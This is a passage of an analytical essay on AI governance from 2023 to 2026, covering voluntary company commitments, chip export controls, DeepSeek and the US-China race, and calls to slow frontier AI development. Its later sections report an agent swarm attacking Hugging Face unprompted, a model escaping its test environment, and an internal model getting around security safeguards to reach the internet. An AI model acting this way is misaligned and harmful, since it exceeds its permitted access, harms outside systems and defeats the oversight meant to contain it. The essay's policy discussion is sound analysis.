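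This objection is stronger against licensing than against the 2023 promises, which placed no burden on outsiders and at first did not cover models weaker than the frontier. The Forum also said it was open to any company that met its criteria. But its founders had written those criteria, and a body that teaches lawmakers about good practice influences the law whether or not it lobbies.

Defenders of open release had a related complaint. Meta had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of its Llama 2 model three days before it signed the White House commitments. The promise to guard weights applied only to "proprietary and unreleased" ones, so Meta could sign without changing its release policy. On the eve of the Bletchley summit, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, joined other researchers in signing a statement organised by Mozilla, which argued that public access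 and scrutiny make AI safer. Opponents answered that anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model and that its developer cannot recall it. Open release also lets more teams compete, which raises the same trade-off that OpenAI's founders faced.

Others thought slowing down would itself do harm. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed the six-month pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, argued in September 2023 that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, so capabilities might leap forward when it ended. She also thought safety researchers would lose the chance to learn from newer models. Even some people who liked the idea of a pause feared a partial one. *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, a forum post that linked to the letter for readers to sign, argued that a few laboratories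 stopping alone would probably have done harm.

The Future of Life Institute could accept that last point, since it had asked for everyone to stop. It also noted that society had held back other technologies, such as human cloning. But no company was earning billions from cloning and no great power thought its security depended on it, which weakens the comparison. Belrose's worry about a sudden leap is harder to answer, because a pause on training alone would allow such a leap. A lasting limit on computing power, which OpenAI had suggested, would do much more to prevent it.

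### The race during the talks

The United States limited China's access to computing power unilaterally. On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The government's stated concerns included China's military use of the technology. Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

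Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, then designed versions for China that computed about as fast but exchanged data with each other more slowly, which kept them under the legal limit. On 17 October 2023 the department rewrote the limit to cover those chips. The next day China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative and criticised the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. Two weeks later both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

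These export controls are the best evidence against reading 2023 as a year of cooperation. They were legally binding, had officials to enforce them, and targeted the input that matters most for speed. The four agreements had none of these features. The US government also did not use its lead to ask American companies to slow down. This weakens the argument that the controls and the agreements fit together because a country that has slowed its rival can more easily be careful itself. That argument would also partly answer Schmidt.

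The companies did not slow down either. On 28 May 2024, a week after the Seoul commitments, OpenAI announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, which did not violate anything it had signed.

### How well the companies kept their word

The White House commitments have had the closest scrutiny. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the team then settled the rest.

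The average score was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% can be right, because no company scored above two-thirds, and the average would be 21% even if all five companies that scored above zero had reached that level. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

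A company with excellent but secret security would score zero on this measure, so the results may understate what companies did. They may also overstate the effect of the promises. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* (2023), a newsletter article, noted that established companies already did much of what they were promising, so a high score does not prove that the pledge changed anything.

Compliance with the later agreements was less consistent. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

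*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed at Seoul had not published a safety framework by November 2025, including all three Chinese companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists only six companies without one, but it leaves out IBM and Samsung, which would account for the difference.

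Stelling and her co-authors, from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks that did exist against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low marks do not only reflect an unrealistic standard. Eight companies appear in both studies:

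| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Safety framework score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The drop from left to right does not mean that the companies got worse, because the columns measure different things. Wang and her co-authors looked for public evidence that a company had done roughly what it promised. SaferAI judged how much a company's written policies would commit it to do, without testing whether it followed them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety documentation that people had expected based on its framework.

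Some frameworks also became weaker. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, under which companies were supposed to identify intolerable risks, because a risk can be intolerable even if a competitor is already taking it.

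The supporters' hope for a second step has partly come true, since California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million if the developer violates its own framework. Federal policy has stayed voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a new White House accord on internal controls and independent audits (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres the same day (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The signatories have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). That would fill the gap O'Brien and Miller pointed out in 2023, though the companies will choose their own auditors.

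## DeepSeek, the Paris summit and the turn to national competition

The promises of 2023 and 2024 were mostly about how companies should behave. The export controls of October 2022 were about China, and over the next three years the rest of American AI policy came to focus on China too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes this turn, describes how a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China. By 2024, some Americans wanted their government to join the race for AGI.

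Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay he published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and that AI systems able to do AI research would then quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In his view, whoever had it first would hold a decisive military advantage. He thought the laboratories' security was too weak to keep their secrets from Chinese spies, so he expected the US government to take over the work by 2027 or 2028.

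Part of his argument was that a two-year lead would give the United States time to stop and fix safety problems, while a two-month lead would not. However, a lead improves safety only if the country that holds it uses some of that time to take precautions.

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI as its first recommendation. Altman had used the same comparison in 2015, but for a project that would belong to the world. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission's report contained little evidence for this.

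### DeepSeek's release

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. R1 works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's comparable model, o1, and let anyone download the weights for free.

The famous figure of about $5.6 million is the cost of training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek calculated it in V3's technical report by multiplying 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers V3's final training and, as DeepSeek wrote, excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000.

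Many investors took the low figure as a sign that AI companies would need fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company in US history. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" and said American industry should be "laser-focused on competing to win". Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response.

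### Amodei's argument for export controls

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the investors two days later in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that the cost of training DeepSeek's V3 was roughly on trend. The cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the best American models of the previous year. It would therefore have been normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much to train as those models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million.

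Amodei also argued that cheaper training would not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend what they save on building smarter models. He expected that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips, so he thought the important question was whether Chinese companies would too.

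If they did, the two countries might start out equal, but Amodei thought China could direct more talent and money to military uses. China might then take a commanding lead, "not just for AI but for everything" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, 2025). If they did not, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, that lead might become permanent. Amodei concluded that the United States should tighten its export controls.

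The step about chips has the best support, some of it from China. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. But shortages also push engineers to economise. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese companies' heavy use of designs that save computing power by activating only part of a model for each piece of text. The claim that China would pull ahead if both countries started level is much more speculative, and the essay offers little evidence for it.

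Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he reconciled export controls with years of warnings about racing. "The two things aren't really opposed," Amodei replied, adding that he was still worried about a race and about the two countries being equally matched. His argument has some merit, since close contests are the dangerous ones in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But Amodei did not call on the leaders to slow down until 2026.

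### Paris and two national plans

Governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI summit that followed those at Bletchley and Seoul. The US vice president, JD Vance, told them he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He also warned against heavy regulation and against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

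About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's joint statement, which called for AI that is open, inclusive, safe and sustainable and for more international coordination. The United States and Britain did not sign. Britain, the host at Bletchley, said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity, partly because it gave too little attention to the risks. The statement was at least as vague as the Bletchley Declaration, so the refusals had little practical effect, but they showed that the American government no longer wanted even a symbolic agreement on AI.

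In July the United States and China published AI plans within three days of each other. The American plan, *Winning the Race*, opens by saying that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It proposes to cut regulation, build data centres, sell complete American AI systems to allies and enforce chip controls more strictly. It also continues safety work under a different label, backing research on understanding and controlling AI systems and government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

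China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* gives a central role to the United Nations and calls for shared safety standards, open-source technology and help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

Each country's plan serves its own interests. The United States has the best chips, so it gains from selling them to friendly countries and withholding them from rivals. Because China is cut off from those chips, it benefits from openness and from rules that the United States does not write. China's plan uses more cooperative language, but neither plan is binding.

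The Trump administration did not consistently treat chips as decisive in the race. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and in July it agreed to allow the sales again. On 2 December, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

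### Is China racing for AGI?

Some Chinese companies are certainly pursuing AGI. Liang has described it as DeepSeek's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's main objective in February 2025. Since its 2017 plan, which alarmed Musk, the Chinese government has aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

A country can try to lead in AI without trying to reach AGI, though. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, but none for reaching AGI. The country's smaller stock of computing power is weak evidence of whether its government is pursuing AGI, because export controls would keep it small whatever the government wanted.

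Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence does not support the claim that the Chinese state is racing the United States to AGI or superintelligence. He thinks the claim is dangerous because it gives companies and officials a reason to resist regulation and could start the race it describes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that people who talk of a "lead in AI" rarely specify what the lead is in. Having a better model does not give a country more drones, and one country could have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories. Bauschard also cites a warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

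Supporters of competition can reply that China's intentions matter less than what it is able to do. If a frontier model gives a country better cyberweapons, its government can use them whether or not it set out to build AGI. Intentions can also change within months, while data centres and chip factories take years to build.

This is a good argument for export controls and for protecting models from theft, but a much weaker one for moving fast. If China is not racing, the United States can slow down and still keep its lead. Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts therefore matter to how fast the United States should go, unless his critics can show that China is close behind and trying to overtake it.

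### The call to slow down

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were asking for a way to slow the race. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement dated July, had 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They feared that AI systems able to automate AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's control, and wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress, but did not commit anyone to using them. A later copy has 1,386 names and a comment from Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder, that the idea "works only if it is done internationally".

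On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on companies to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which he had thought in 2025 could make a lead last. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, that summer without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

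Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying the dangers of those weak models, he wrote, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 were capable enough to learn from, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
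2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed that afternoon and that Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was right but the details needed work. Three of the four men had been on opposite sides of the founding of OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg's view that every laboratory already has the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely at its own pace.

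### The limit set by China

Amodei still treated AI development as a national race. He wrote that pacing would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian states. He thought that if American companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would overtake them and then run the same risks with less care or dominate democracies militarily.

This limit is hard to reconcile with his hopes for the extra time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American lead in research at only a few months. If so, the United States cannot gain a year or two under Amodei's rule unless China slows down too.

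Parrack responds by measuring the lead in computing power. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and as AI does more of the research, more computing power means faster research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore keep pace using less than a third of its computing power and spend the rest on safety and security. Parrack acknowledges that this advantage would shrink if China pooled its chips in one project or if the export controls failed. The theft of a model would also transfer much of the lead at once.

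Amodei also thought some agreements with China were possible. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the steps he had in mind, from a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, through testing before release, to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

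### Objections from Washington and from critics of the industry

David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries without the same scruples catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

Trump also pushed back, in a burst of social media posts about winning. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) praised his instincts. Two weeks later, however, Trump's White House finalized its voluntary safety accord with six companies. The White House seems to have considered safety measures acceptable as long as they did not cause the United States to lose its lead.

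In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) questioned who would be in charge. He accepted that Amodei was sincere but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public and would benefit from each of Amodei's proposals. Amodei modelled the embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, who have power because the law places them in banks. Evaluators who depend on a company for access, and perhaps for their next job, might end up like the auditors who failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

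Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, which answers part of this objection. His proposal does not settle who pays them, and Anthropic can withdraw their access until a law passes.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI's actions partly answered Sacks's dare. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had already paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. It delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a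 model learns from rewards. Because both pauses followed incidents with OpenAI's own models, they are weak evidence of whether it would slow down for a danger it had not yet seen.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

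In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit self-improvement and the pace of the frontier. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of at least 60 days.

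*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considered a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. It assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six of 60 days total almost a year, the low end of what Amodei had said he wanted in September. These totals are upper limits, because older models and human researchers would keep working during each wait. The shorter wait still gives people time to examine a new model before it helps to build the next.

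Amodei continued to reject a halt, partly because he believed authoritarian states "must not" build AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his answer to the worry about China, which was that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He backed three bills, including the Chip Security Act. The case for national competition outlasted 2025, but by the end of 2026 Amodei was using the American lead as a reason the country could slow down.

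### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to little in writing on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. The channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

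Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more definite agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.
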